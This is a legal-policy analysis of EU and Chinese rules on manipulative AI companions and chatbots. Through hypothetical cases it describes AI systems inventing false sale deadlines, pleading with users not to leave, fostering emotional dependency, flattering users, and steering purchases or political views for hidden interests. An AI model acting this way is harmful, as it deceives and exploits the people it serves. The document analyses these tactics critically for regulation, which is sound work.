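Defenders of Article 5 have good reasons for keeping its ban on manipulation narrow. The ban applies to everything from toys to political chatbots, and violating it can cost a company 7% of its turnover. If it covered every attempt to influence people through emotion, cautious companies would probably stop their systems from warning smokers about cancer or encouraging patients to take their medicine. A narrow ban avoids this, and other laws deal with lesser manipulation. Vague wording also helps, because a fixed list of techniques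 would soon be out of date.

The reply is convincing for Case A because consumer law bans the false deadline more clearly than the AI Act could, and does so without requiring serious harm. The false-deadline rule shows that a list of banned tactics can work well when combined with a general clause.

It is much less convincing for Case B. No other EU law clearly covers a standalone companion that openly pressures an adult to keep talking, at least until he is paying for something or has come to serious harm. There is a similar gap for a political chatbot's false statements when no business is selling anything and no individual voter suffers much. Defenders of the Act can fairly say that Article 5 was never meant to solve every problem, but then they need to explain which law should cover these cases. The EU's proposed KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act would address parts of the gap.

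## What would the EU's 2026 proposals add?

The European Commission has proposed two laws that would let authorities act against manipulative design without proving significant harm. The KIDS Act would require chatbot providers to avoid features likely to make minors emotionally dependent. The Digital Fairness Act would ban manipulative interfaces for consumers of any age, but would mostly leave adults to switch off addictive features themselves.

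Neither proposal is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on both and may change anything described here. In early December, the Digital Fairness Act had yet to go through the legislative procedure, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports no timeline for it.

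### Emotional dependency in the KIDS Act

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Much of it concerns children's social media accounts, but Article 14 covers AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use. According to Mondaq's *The EU’s KIDS Act*, the proposal treats an AI companion as a system designed for sustained, personalised interaction that simulates or facilitates a relationship. Chatbots limited to specialised tasks, such as some customer-service systems, are not "general", according to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*. Article 14 therefore covers an all-purpose chatbot that teenagers use for homework, but probably not the shopping assistant in Case A.

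Providers would have to avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependencies. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. The proposed text seems less strict. In *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, Zarkos (2026) interprets it as allowing a chatbot to have a human-like manner and an emotional tone, and even to seem close to the user, as long as this is unlikely to create dependency.

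Suppose the user in Case B is 15. Under the AI Act, an authority would have to show that the companion's pleading caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under Article 14, it would only have to show that the pleading simulates a relationship and is likely to make minors dependent. The company would also gain little by arguing that nobody told the companion to plead, because the duty covers "system behaviours" as well as design features. Roeingh (2026) objects in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 14 does not expressly address training, which produces much of this behaviour. The gap seems minor, because a provider that must prevent a behaviour has to deal with its cause.

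The man in Case B is an adult, so Article 14 would help him only as a side effect. If teenagers can use the same app, the company might stop the pleading for everyone, or it might check ages and keep it for adults.

The phrase "likely to create emotional dependencies" is the hardest to interpret. An AI companion that comforts a lonely teenager is useful partly because the teenager becomes attached to it. Roeingh suggests some warning signs: the companion acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

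There is little direct evidence to settle this. Zarkos describes an experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang in which 284 pairs of adolescents and parents compared written chatbot replies in two styles. The adolescents felt closer to the more relational chatbot and trusted it more. Those who preferred it tended to report more stress and anxiety and worse family relationships, but the experiment doesn't show that chatbots caused these problems or that dependence would follow.

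Article 14 would nonetheless require providers to test for risks to minors' health, safety, rights and development before release. No company can realistically watch children for a year to see whether they become dependent on a companion, and it would be wrong to try. Providers would more likely test for warning signs, such as how often the companion objects when a simulated teenager says goodbye. Passing such a test would show only that the companion avoids the tactics tested.

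Monitoring after release is therefore essential, and Article 14 would require it, along with a response to serious incidents involving minors. Micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring, which is questionable because a companion app with very few staff can have a very large number of users.

Children under 13 could use these systems only under parental control. A social network, video-sharing service or online game that contains a chatbot would not be allowed to activate it automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it. Providers of chatbots and companions could face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

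### The memory problem

Article 14(1)(b) would by default stop a chatbot from using a minor's earlier conversations, or any analysis of them, in later ones. Roeingh imagines a companion chatbot that mentions a child's loneliness the day before, says it missed them and promises always to be there. None of these messages looks harmful alone, but months of them may teach the child to rely on the chatbot instead of on people. A chatbot that couldn't use earlier conversations would be much less convincing.

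A chatbot that can't use earlier conversations also can't follow up on what a child said yesterday about suicide. If she then writes that she has given her guitar to a friend, it may praise her generosity and miss a possible warning sign. The proposal therefore makes an exception where using earlier information is necessary to protect the minor's safety.

The exception is sensible but difficult to apply, because the system has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. Suppose a provider uses a classifier that wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations, like the judge in the earlier worked example, and stores every flagged conversation in full. The chance that a child who is in no danger has at least one of her first 30 conversations flagged is

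1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

if the false alarms are independent. Nearly four in five such children would soon have a companion that remembered something private about them. Conversations that sound distressed are also the most useful ones for deepening an attachment. A stricter classifier would store fewer of them but miss more children in danger.

A better solution is to limit what the system keeps and how it may use that information. The provider could store a short, dated note that the child mentioned suicidal thoughts. The chatbot could use the note to recognise danger and direct her to help, but not to tell her it had been worrying about her all day. The note would still be very sensitive, so the provider would need to delete it after a fixed period.

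Two details could weaken the memory limit. Zarkos stresses that it is a default setting, not a ban. If minors can turn memory on, a companion may ask them to, "so that I never forget you". The final text should rule this out. Legislators also need to define when an interaction ends, because a companion app may present years of messages as a single conversation.

Making a companion app forget its users would not stop it from pleading with them, either. The apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested pleaded after only four exchanges with a new user.

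### A new consumer law

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Despite its name, the Act would cover shops as well as websites, because it would replace the whole Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, would rather call it the Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation. Each member state has to write a directive into its own law, but a regulation applies directly, so a single text would replace 27 national versions. The existing rules on misleading and aggressive selling would largely carry over.

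Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The ban would cover operating an interface as well as designing or organising one, according to the law firm William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026). An annex lists practices that would always be unfair, including ten dark patterns. (Jones Day counts 52 practices and CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* counts 62, perhaps because only the higher count includes the dark patterns.) The dark patterns include false claims of scarcity, fake notifications, shaming people who refuse an offer and repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision. The Commission could add further digital practices without new legislation.

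This would change little for Case A, because the false deadline is already illegal. The ban on false scarcity would cover a likely next tactic, falsely claiming that only one washing machine is left.

Two other changes matter more for companions. Article 3(3) would write into law the Commission's guidance on the current directive, which already treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Article 5(3) would recognise that people can be vulnerable because of their personal circumstances, not just their age or disability. If a practice mainly affects such people and the trader could reasonably foresee their vulnerability, authorities would judge it by its effect on an average member of the group, according to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Loneliness could plausibly count here, although the Commission's AI Act guidelines exclude it as a specific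 vulnerability. A company that sells companions to lonely people would struggle to argue that it could not foresee this vulnerability.

Together, these changes would make Case B much easier for an authority to prove. The man decides to keep using the service, which is a transactional decision even if he pays nothing that night. The authority would have to show that the plea was likely to manipulate people like him, but not that he lost sleep for a year or became dependent. The blacklist might remove the need to prove likely manipulation, since begging someone not to leave resembles both shaming them for refusing and repeatedly trying to reverse their decision.

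However, the company could argue that a sentence written by a language model isn't part of the "interface" in the way a button is. The word "operating" in Article 10 suggests a broader reading, and a chatbot has little interface apart from its replies. Legislators could prevent a long dispute by mentioning conversations explicitly.

Like the directive, the proposal would do nothing about a campaign chatbot that misleads voters.

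### Agents that buy things

Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some purchases or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, Article 26(4)(b) would require the agent to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that this would apply even if the consumer had given the agent full autonomy.

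Suppose a man lets an agent reorder his household supplies without asking him. If a detergent company pays the agent's provider whenever the agent proposes its brand, the agent would have to tell him about the payment and wait for his approval. CIOtrends quotes Christoph Busch, a lawyer at the University of Osnabrück, as saying that the duty to disclose is meant to keep agents from becoming "double agents".

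CIOtrends also reports that the law firm Bristows has asked whether a commission paid after a completed sale counts as payment "for proposing" a contract, and whether a seller's own agent has a conflict of interest. If the answer to both is no, the rule would miss some of the most direct financial incentives to manipulate. Article 26 does not cover financial services, where Akbulut and colleagues found some of their largest effects on beliefs.

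Article 26 would cover the assistant in Case A only if it could place the order itself. Even then, the customer would learn from the disclosure who was paying for the advice, but not that the deadline was false. If most agents earn commissions, customers may also get so many requests for confirmation that they approve them without reading them.

### Addictive design as a legal category

Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (August 2025) noted that EU law had no official definition of "addictive design". *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions. Operative provisions create duties, whereas a law's preamble only helps people interpret them.

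The new category would let authorities object to a feature because it encourages excessive or compulsive use, without identifying a particular bad purchase. The category also needs a standard for how much use is excessive, since two hours a day of Spanish practice with a chatbot may do someone good. Emotional dependency is a different problem from excessive use, because someone who uses a companion for ten minutes a day may be unable to make a decision without it. Article 14 of the KIDS Act would address both problems for minors.

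For adults, Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would mainly require an off switch for certain features. These include autoplay, endless scrolling and "certain AI interactions", according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists "simulated relationships" among them, so the requirement probably covers the companion in Case B. It less clearly covers a general chatbot that prolongs conversations by ending every answer with an offer to continue, since that doesn't require a simulated relationship.

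An off switch also suits autoplay better than it suits a companion. People can still watch videos without autoplay, but turning off the simulated relationship would remove most of what makes the product a companion. The man in Case B would need a switch that stopped only the pleading. He might not look for one, since De Freitas and colleagues found that the most effective tactic didn't make people want to quit more.

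| Rule | What an authority would have to show | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 (in force) | A distorted decision and significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Almost certainly no violation | Depends on the harm |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposed) | A simulated relationship likely to make minors dependent | Probably outside it | Covered only if minors can use the app |
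| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | An interface likely to deceive, manipulate or materially distort economic behaviour | Violation if replies count as interface | Probable violation if replies count as interface |
| Digital Fairness Act, blacklist (proposed) | That the banned practice took place | Violation | Possible violation |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | A covered feature that adults cannot turn off | Not relevant | Probably covered |

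### Who would enforce it

A separate proposal would revise the Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation. National authorities now enforce consumer law, but the proposal would give the Commission its first direct powers to investigate companies in large-scale cases and fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, as TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* reports. Companies based outside the EU would have to appoint a representative inside it.

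The increase could be large. Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, including €3 billion from the countries where it broke the rules. In coordinated cases today, a country may set its maximum fine as low as 4% of the €3 billion, or €120 million. Under the proposals, the Commission could fine the company up to €600 million.

The Commission's powers would cover infringements that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states (18 of the 27) that together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. National authorities would still handle cases involving a companion app popular in only a few countries. Consumers, organisations and competitors could still bring their own claims.

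### Is an off switch enough?

Critics of Article 17 say it relies on users to switch off features designed to overcome their resistance. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, who calls the opt-out a "historic mistake". Her Belgian colleague Kathleen Van Brempt says addictive design undermines the choice that opting out requires. Van Brempt's Social Democratic group wants such features off until a user explicitly turns them on. Before the proposal, the *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) from BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, had called for fairness "by design and by default".

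The Commission considered turning off attention-maximising features by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, says it rejected the idea partly because the change would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She points out that 58% of the consultation's respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. That figure leaves out respondents who opposed action, so it doesn't show what the public wants.

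She also fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so annoying that people blamed the law. This is a good warning, but it also applies to an opt-in, because cookie banners ask people to opt in. Companies would have good reason to keep asking users to turn autoplay back on. The proposed ban on evading the digital fairness rules through interface design might limit such requests.

The choice of default matters most for features that people tolerate but would never request. Many adults would turn on autoplay, but hardly anyone would turn on a setting that makes an AI companion beg. Legislators could ban features that almost nobody would turn on and keep the off switch for the rest. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether some addictive features might already violate the proposal's general bans even if users can switch them off. If the final text leaves this unclear, companies will use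 the off switch as a defence.

### Is a new law necessary?

DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, argued before the proposal appeared that existing law already addressed false urgency, manipulative design and addictive features, and that the proposal would merely duplicate it. Apple, Google and TikTok made similar arguments in the public consultation, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*.

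Existing law covers some of these practices. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design violated the Digital Services Act, according to its reply to Parliament (European Commission, 2026). The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) says in *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms* that such design may also violate the GDPR. The industry's argument is nearly right for Case A, because stopping the false deadline requires enforcement rather than another ban.

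The argument is much weaker for companions. The Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative interfaces probably doesn't cover a standalone app. Italy's data protection authority took action over the companion app Replika in April 2025, but that case concerned transparency, the legal basis for using data and poor age checks, not how the companion treated its users. Existing bans have not eliminated ordinary dark patterns either. The Commission says more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps contain manipulative tactics. This is a better argument for stronger enforcement than for new prohibitions, though a blacklist makes enforcement easier because an authority has less to prove.

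The industry's complaint about overlap is more convincing. A social network with a chatbot for teenagers could be subject to the KIDS Act, the Digital Services Act, the AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Fairness Act at once. Complying with the KIDS Act would not prove that a platform met all its duties to minors under the Digital Services Act, according to National Law Review's *The EU KIDS Act*. Legal 500 reports that more specific EU rules, including the AI Act and the KIDS Act, would override the Digital Fairness Act where they conflict with it, but this helps companies only if they can identify the conflict.

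The Commission estimates that the Digital Fairness Act could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026). This figure includes the value of lost time, so it depends partly on the value assigned to an hour of unwanted scrolling, and it can't be compared directly with what companies would spend on lawyers and redesign.

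## What does Chinese law prohibit?

Chinese law prohibits AI companions from inducing emotional dependency in users of any age, from manipulating their emotions to push them into harmful decisions, and from obstructing them when they want to leave. These rules are in the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the bodies responsible for economic planning, industry, policing and market regulation issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover only continuing emotional interaction, so most shopping assistants fall under other Chinese laws.

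The law firm City-Yuwa has published all 32 articles in Japanese as 国家インターネット情報弁公室's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarizes them in detail in English.

### Which systems the Measures cover

Article 2 covers services that simulate a person's personality, way of thinking and communication style, and that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction. That interaction includes care, companionship and support through text, images, audio or video. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. A homework helper that starts giving a child continuing emotional support could therefore lose its exemption.

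The Measures don't define "emotional". Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 (2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*, that people understand the word differently and that it is unclear how much emotion brings a service under the rules. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), two legal scholars at Xiamen University suggest four signs that a service is emotional: it interacts with the same user over many exchanges, adapts to that user's history, goes beyond the task to offer comfort, and exists mainly to build a relationship. A general-purpose chatbot that remembers a user's worries might show the first three signs but not the last. The scholars don't require all four, so their test wouldn't settle whether the rules cover such a chatbot.

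It is also unclear whether the Measures bind foreign companies. Latham & Watkins think this unlikely, because the 2023 rules on generative AI mention foreign providers and the Measures do not. But 贾 and 龙 (2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, thought the draft Measures, which had similar wording to the final version, could cover services offered from abroad.

### Manipulation and dependency

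The two most relevant bans are in Article 8. The first forbids excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependency or addiction, and damaging their real relationships. "Excessively catering to users" is close to a legal description of sycophancy. The second forbids using emotional manipulation or similar means to induce users to make unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. The law firm Han Kun thinks this covers improperly steering users' purchases and investments (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*).

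English accounts of the first ban differ on whether an authority must show damage to the user's relationships as well as dependency. Latham & Watkins join the two with "and", which suggests that it must. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* uses "or", so dependency would be enough. The Chinese wording has no conjunction at that point. Requiring both seems the more natural reading, but it would make the ban much harder to enforce, since a lonely user may have few relationships to damage.

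Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. If a companion learned from users' ratings to plead with them, the company could deny that this was ever a goal. However, Article 10 also requires providers to monitor their systems, promptly correct faults and be able to warn users about excessive dependence. A company that knows its companion pleads with users would therefore have trouble defending a decision not to correct this.

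The Measures also require providers to make replies safer with methods such as adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave (Article 11). The EU's proposed KIDS Act does not expressly require this.

### Reminders, exits and emergencies

Under Article 18, providers must tell users clearly that they are dealing with AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must remind them of this with a pop-up or something equally noticeable. Providers must also give every user a reminder about the time after each two hours of continuous use. The Measures don't define "continuous", so someone who closes the app after 110 minutes and returns ten minutes later might never see the reminder.

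Article 19 is stricter. Providers must offer an easy way to exit, stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction or by other means.

Article 13 requires an AI companion to calm users in extreme emotional states and encourage them to seek help. If a user shows a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Article 12 requires providers to collect these contact details in advance.

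This duty could save lives, but people who confide in an AI companion because they can't talk to their family may stop mentioning suicide if they know the company will call their family. Limiting the duty to clear signs of danger reduces this problem, though a provider that fears punishment may still call too readily.

### Case B under the Measures

The companion in Case B offers continuing emotional interaction, so the Measures apply. It probably violates Article 19 when it begs the man to stay after he says he is going to bed. The conversation itself would be most of the evidence, since an authority would not have to show that he lost sleep or became dependent, or that anyone at the company wanted the companion to plead.

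The company's best defence is that saying good night isn't a request to leave the service. Article 19 lists window controls, voice commands and typed keywords, and the man used none of these if "keyword" means a fixed command such as "exit". But the list is open-ended, and a plea not to go makes sense only as a reply to someone who is leaving. If regulators accepted the company's reading, the article would cover a broken exit button but little of what De Freitas and colleagues found when they tested companion apps.

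The broader reading of Article 19 would also cover the promise of "one more thing". Customers are unlikely to punish a company for that tactic, so a legal ban is especially useful.

Article 19 does not help if the companion waits until morning to write that it missed him all night. An authority would have to rely on Article 8 and show induced dependency, probably over months of conversations. A reminder under Article 18 would do little in either situation, because the man already knows he is talking to a program and that it is late.

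### Minors and older people

Article 14 bans virtual partners, virtual relatives and other virtual intimate relationships for everyone under 18. For other human-like services, children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent. Providers must also offer a mode for minors with time limits and regular reminders of real life, and let guardians receive risk alerts, block particular characters and limit spending.

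A Chinese regulator needs to show only that a company offered a minor a virtual girlfriend, while the EU's proposed KIDS Act would ask whether a simulated relationship is likely to create dependency. The Chinese test is much easier to apply, but it doesn't cover every kind of attachment. A 15-year-old can apparently still have an AI best friend, unless "intimate relationships" includes close friendship or the product violates the general ban on inducing dependency.

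Providers have to identify minors while protecting their privacy. Xue thinks a company must recheck the age of a user who behaves like a child, even if the user passed the first check. China's real-name registration should make minors easier to identify than in Europe, but Just Security notes that children can register with an adult's identity or phone number.

Article 15 requires companies to give older people guidance on healthy use, prominent risk warnings and prompt answers to requests for help. 董 and 汪 criticise the Measures for judging vulnerability by age alone, which gives no special protection to an adult with a serious mental illness. They propose that companies assess users' mental condition before offering features such as a customised partner, and that users be able to contest the result. This would give AI companion companies a file on each customer's mental health. The gap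 is real but less serious than a similar one in the EU, because the Chinese bans on inducing dependency and obstructing users who try to leave protect every adult.

### Assessment and penalties

A provider of any size must carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial cyberspace authority when it launches a human-like service or adds a human-like feature. It must do so again after a major technical change, when risks to national security or the public interest arise, or when the service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check the assessment and can refuse to list an app that breaks the rules.

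Under Article 23, the assessment covers the provider's safeguards, training data, emergency procedures and complaint handling, as well as users' ages and how long they spend on the service. Just Security points out that emotional dependency isn't a separate item. A provider could report long average sessions without finding out whether people use its companion because they enjoy it or because they can't stop. Testing how the companion responds when users say goodbye would add little to the cost of the assessment.

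The fines are small, so the power to close a service is a much stronger deterrent. If another law already sets a penalty, that penalty applies. Otherwise, the authorities begin with a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the fault, and they may suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and may fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000 at most). For an app with a million users, the maximum fine is 0.2 yuan per user.

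### What changed after the draft

The Cyberspace Administration (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) published a draft on 27 December 2025. Only the final text, shown in the right-hand column, is law. It is looser than the draft in some respects and stricter in others.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction with a human-like system | Only continuing emotional interaction, with exemptions |
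| Manipulated decisions | Bans algorithmic manipulation, misleading information and "emotional traps" | Bans emotional manipulation and similar means, if the decision harms the user's rights or interests |
| Dependency | Forbidden as a design goal | Also forbidden as an activity, along with excessive catering to users |
| Leaving | No obstruction | No obstruction, including by continuing the interaction |
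| Suicide risk | A person takes over the conversation | The provider helps; no human takeover required |
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual intimate relationships; consent under 14 for other services |
| Older people | No simulated relatives | Ban dropped |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent needed | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
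| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The final text is clearly better than the draft for Case B. Its new wording about continuing the interaction describes the companion's behaviour, and it directly bans inducing dependency, which the draft did not. It is weaker on manipulated decisions, because an authority now has to show harm to the user's rights or interests, and the text no longer explicitly mentions misleading information.

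The regulator's public explanation, as reported by 程 (2026) in *告别“赛博恋人”？*, covers why China needed the Measures but not why the draft changed. An official said that human-like services had great potential in culture, childcare and care for older people, but also endangered minors, information security and users' lives. We can only guess why the regulator changed the draft, but some of the changes have plausible reasons. 贾 and 龙 had written in January that "emotional interaction" might need a clearer definition, and the final text narrows the term. Requiring a person to take over every suicidal conversation would have required a large trained staff. The draft's ban on simulated relatives could have stopped a widow from talking with a simulation of her husband, which some older people might find comforting.

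### Earlier rules and Case A

The shopping assistant in Case A is probably exempt as customer service, since it sells a washing machine without forming a lasting relationship. If a shop gave its assistant a warm personality and had it remember customers and ask about their lives between purchases, it would lose the exemption and Article 8 would apply. However, an invented deadline is more a lie than emotional manipulation, and would have fitted the draft better.

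Other laws cover more ordinary manipulation. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms apply to shopping recommendations and to algorithms that generate content. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), these rules prohibit unreasonable price discrimination based on consumers' preferences and habits, and require an option to turn off personalised recommendations. Article 8 also forbids algorithm models that induce users to become addicted or spend excessively. Buying one unnecessary washing machine would hardly count as excessive spending, but an assistant that learned which customers give in to false deadlines and kept targeting them could well violate this rule.

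The most direct protection comes from ordinary consumer law, as in the EU. China's Consumer Rights Protection Law forbids false or misleading claims about goods and lets defrauded customers claim three times the price as extra compensation. If a court treated the false deadline as fraud, a customer who paid 3,000 yuan for the machine could claim an extra 9,000.

The 2023 measures on generative AI cover nearly any service that generates content for the public, so they apply much more widely than the companion rules. They regulate training data, content moderation and complaints, and require providers to keep minors from relying too heavily on generative AI or becoming addicted to it. The companion rules also address overreliance and addiction among adults, but only for emotional services. Companion providers have to comply with both.

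China also introduced ethics reviews for AI in spring 2026. Latham & Watkins date the rules to 20 March, while 段 and colleagues say they were published and took effect on 2 April. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up a committee to review it. Outside experts must also review some projects, including human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. The Han Kun lawyers think that companion robots may fall into this category. A company can skip the expert review if another approval or filing already includes ethics as a condition, so a companion's security assessment and algorithm filing might replace it.

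A review like this could catch a harmful design, such as a character written to resent being left alone, before release. It is less likely to catch a tactic the model later learns from users' ratings, unless the company repeats the review.

### How companies responded in July 2026

The largest companies closed their features for user-made "agents" instead of adapting them. Most of the controversy was about agents with a fixed personality and a long memory, which people had built as friends, lovers or copies of dead relatives. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its agents on 30 June. On 4 July, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would close theirs on 15 July, the day the Measures took effect. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, according to Just Security, though only some of them used agents.

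*元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能，AI拟人互动新规将施行* (甄, 2026) reports that the companies also removed agents that only performed tasks, although the Measures exempt such tools. In 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, linked the closures to long-term memory and assigned personalities, which can make an agent feel like a real person. A company with a huge catalogue of user-made agents may have found it cheaper to remove them all than to decide which ones broke the rules.

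Xue attributes the closures mainly to the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the rules. Commercial reasons may also have contributed, since casual conversations with agents use a lot of computing power and bring in little money, according to an analysis cited in 聯合新聞網's *陸AI擬人化互動新規15日上路 豆包、千問AI代理同日下線*. Doubao's notice mentioned only product adjustments. Regulators were also applying pressure, and those in Shanghai had reported the removal of more than 14,000 agents by early July, according to 星岛头条's *AI拟人化管理办法7.15实施 豆包及通义千问同日下线智能体功能* (2026).

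Just Security describes some users mourning the loss of agents modelled on dead relatives and others angry at losing a companion they had come to see as a lover, while some parents were relieved. Doubao let users view and save their conversations until 15 October, but these don't replace the companion. A sudden closure may itself harm someone who is already dependent on a companion. Article 20 requires providers to announce a closure in advance where possible, but it sets no minimum notice period and doesn't require them to help users through it.

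AI companions remained available in China after the closures. Doubao directed its users to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, where users talk to characters, and smaller apps kept running. A Beijing Daily investigation cited by Just Security found that Maoxiang's minor mode offered only four characters, all tutors or homework helpers. But the app's privacy policy said only that it "may" require age verification. If dependent users move to apps with weaker safeguards, the Measures will have made the biggest companies safer but done little for those users.

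### China and the EU compared

The table compares the Measures with the EU's existing ban on manipulative AI.

| | China: Interim Measures | EU: AI Act, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A human-like service with continuing emotional interaction | A manipulative or deceptive technique, or exploitation of certain vulnerabilities, in almost any AI system |
| Need to prove harm | None for obstructed exits or missing reminders; some for manipulated decisions and perhaps for dependency | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |
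| Duties before release | Security assessment at launch, algorithm filing and app-store checks | No separate assessment for manipulation, but providers must not release a prohibited system |
| Regulator | Cyberspace Administration and its provincial offices, with other authorities | AI Office or national authorities |
| Penalties | Warnings, suspension or closure, and fines of up to 200,000 yuan | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies |

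China regulates a type of product rather than banning a type of influence wherever it occurs, as the EU does. The Chinese approach works better for Case B, because a regulator can act on a simple fact, such as whether the companion kept talking after the man asked to leave. But the EU's ban also covers a chatbot with no personality that cheats people out of their savings, which in China would probably fall under laws other than the Measures.

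The difference in fines matters less than it seems, because a European authority must prove significant harm before it can impose the AI Act's €35 million fine, whereas a Chinese authority can suspend a service over a much smaller problem if the provider refuses to fix it. But a company that corrects each fault when told to may lose almost nothing in China, so the Measures give it little financial reason to look for faults before the authorities find them.

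### Protection and political control

Supporters of the Measures value them for treating dependency as a harm in itself, at any age. Just Security contrasts this with American state laws, which concentrate on suicide, sexual content and children. An AI companion can make an adult dependent without mentioning suicide or claiming to be human, so those laws could fail to cover it. 辛 (2026) compares the Chinese draft with the laws of New York and California in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, and argues that the two states leave users to decide what relationship they want with AI and intervene only in extreme cases, whereas China recognises that users are vulnerable within such relationships. The Chinese view fits the evidence on sycophancy better, since people tend to prefer and trust systems that flatter them.

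The political objection is that the same Measures enforce censorship. Article 8 bans content that incites subversion, violates "core socialist values" or promotes "historical nihilism", a label the authorities use for accounts of history that challenge the Communist Party's own. Article 11 requires training data to conform to core socialist values too. The Measures don't limit the state's own influence on what companions tell people. A companion trained to lead a lonely user gently towards the official view of a protest would comply with these rules, even if the user never learned that it had been trained to do so.

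Article 16 restricts sharing conversations with third parties, but its exception for sharing that the law provides for also creates a privacy risk. A user who tells an AI companion that he is angry about politics is therefore better protected from advertisers than from the state.

This objection is not a reason to reject the rules on dependency. Article 19 contains nothing political, and another country could adopt it without the censorship in Article 8. In China, however, the Cyberspace Administration enforces both articles, and it can demand changes to a companion for pleading with users or for talking too freely about politics. Outsiders will have difficulty telling which of these prompted a demand unless the regulator publishes its reasons in detail.

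## How could a regulator prove and punish a violation?

A regulator that can read the conversations can often prove that a chatbot used a manipulative tactic. The AI Act's general ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), also requires proof that the tactic changed somebody's decision and caused significant harm, which is much harder to establish. By early December 2026, there was no publicly reported decision that a company had violated that ban. Authorities and courts have acted against chatbot companies, but on other legal grounds.

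The lack of cases is weak evidence that the ban is unworkable, because authorities could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), in May member states were still designating national authorities and had no concrete cases to judge the ban by.

### The complaint

The customer in Case A has to notice that something is wrong before she can complain. She might notice if she sees the same discount the next morning, but a customer who doesn't look again won't find out. Even a customer who does notice can't tell whether the assistant lied to anyone else, because her conversation was private.

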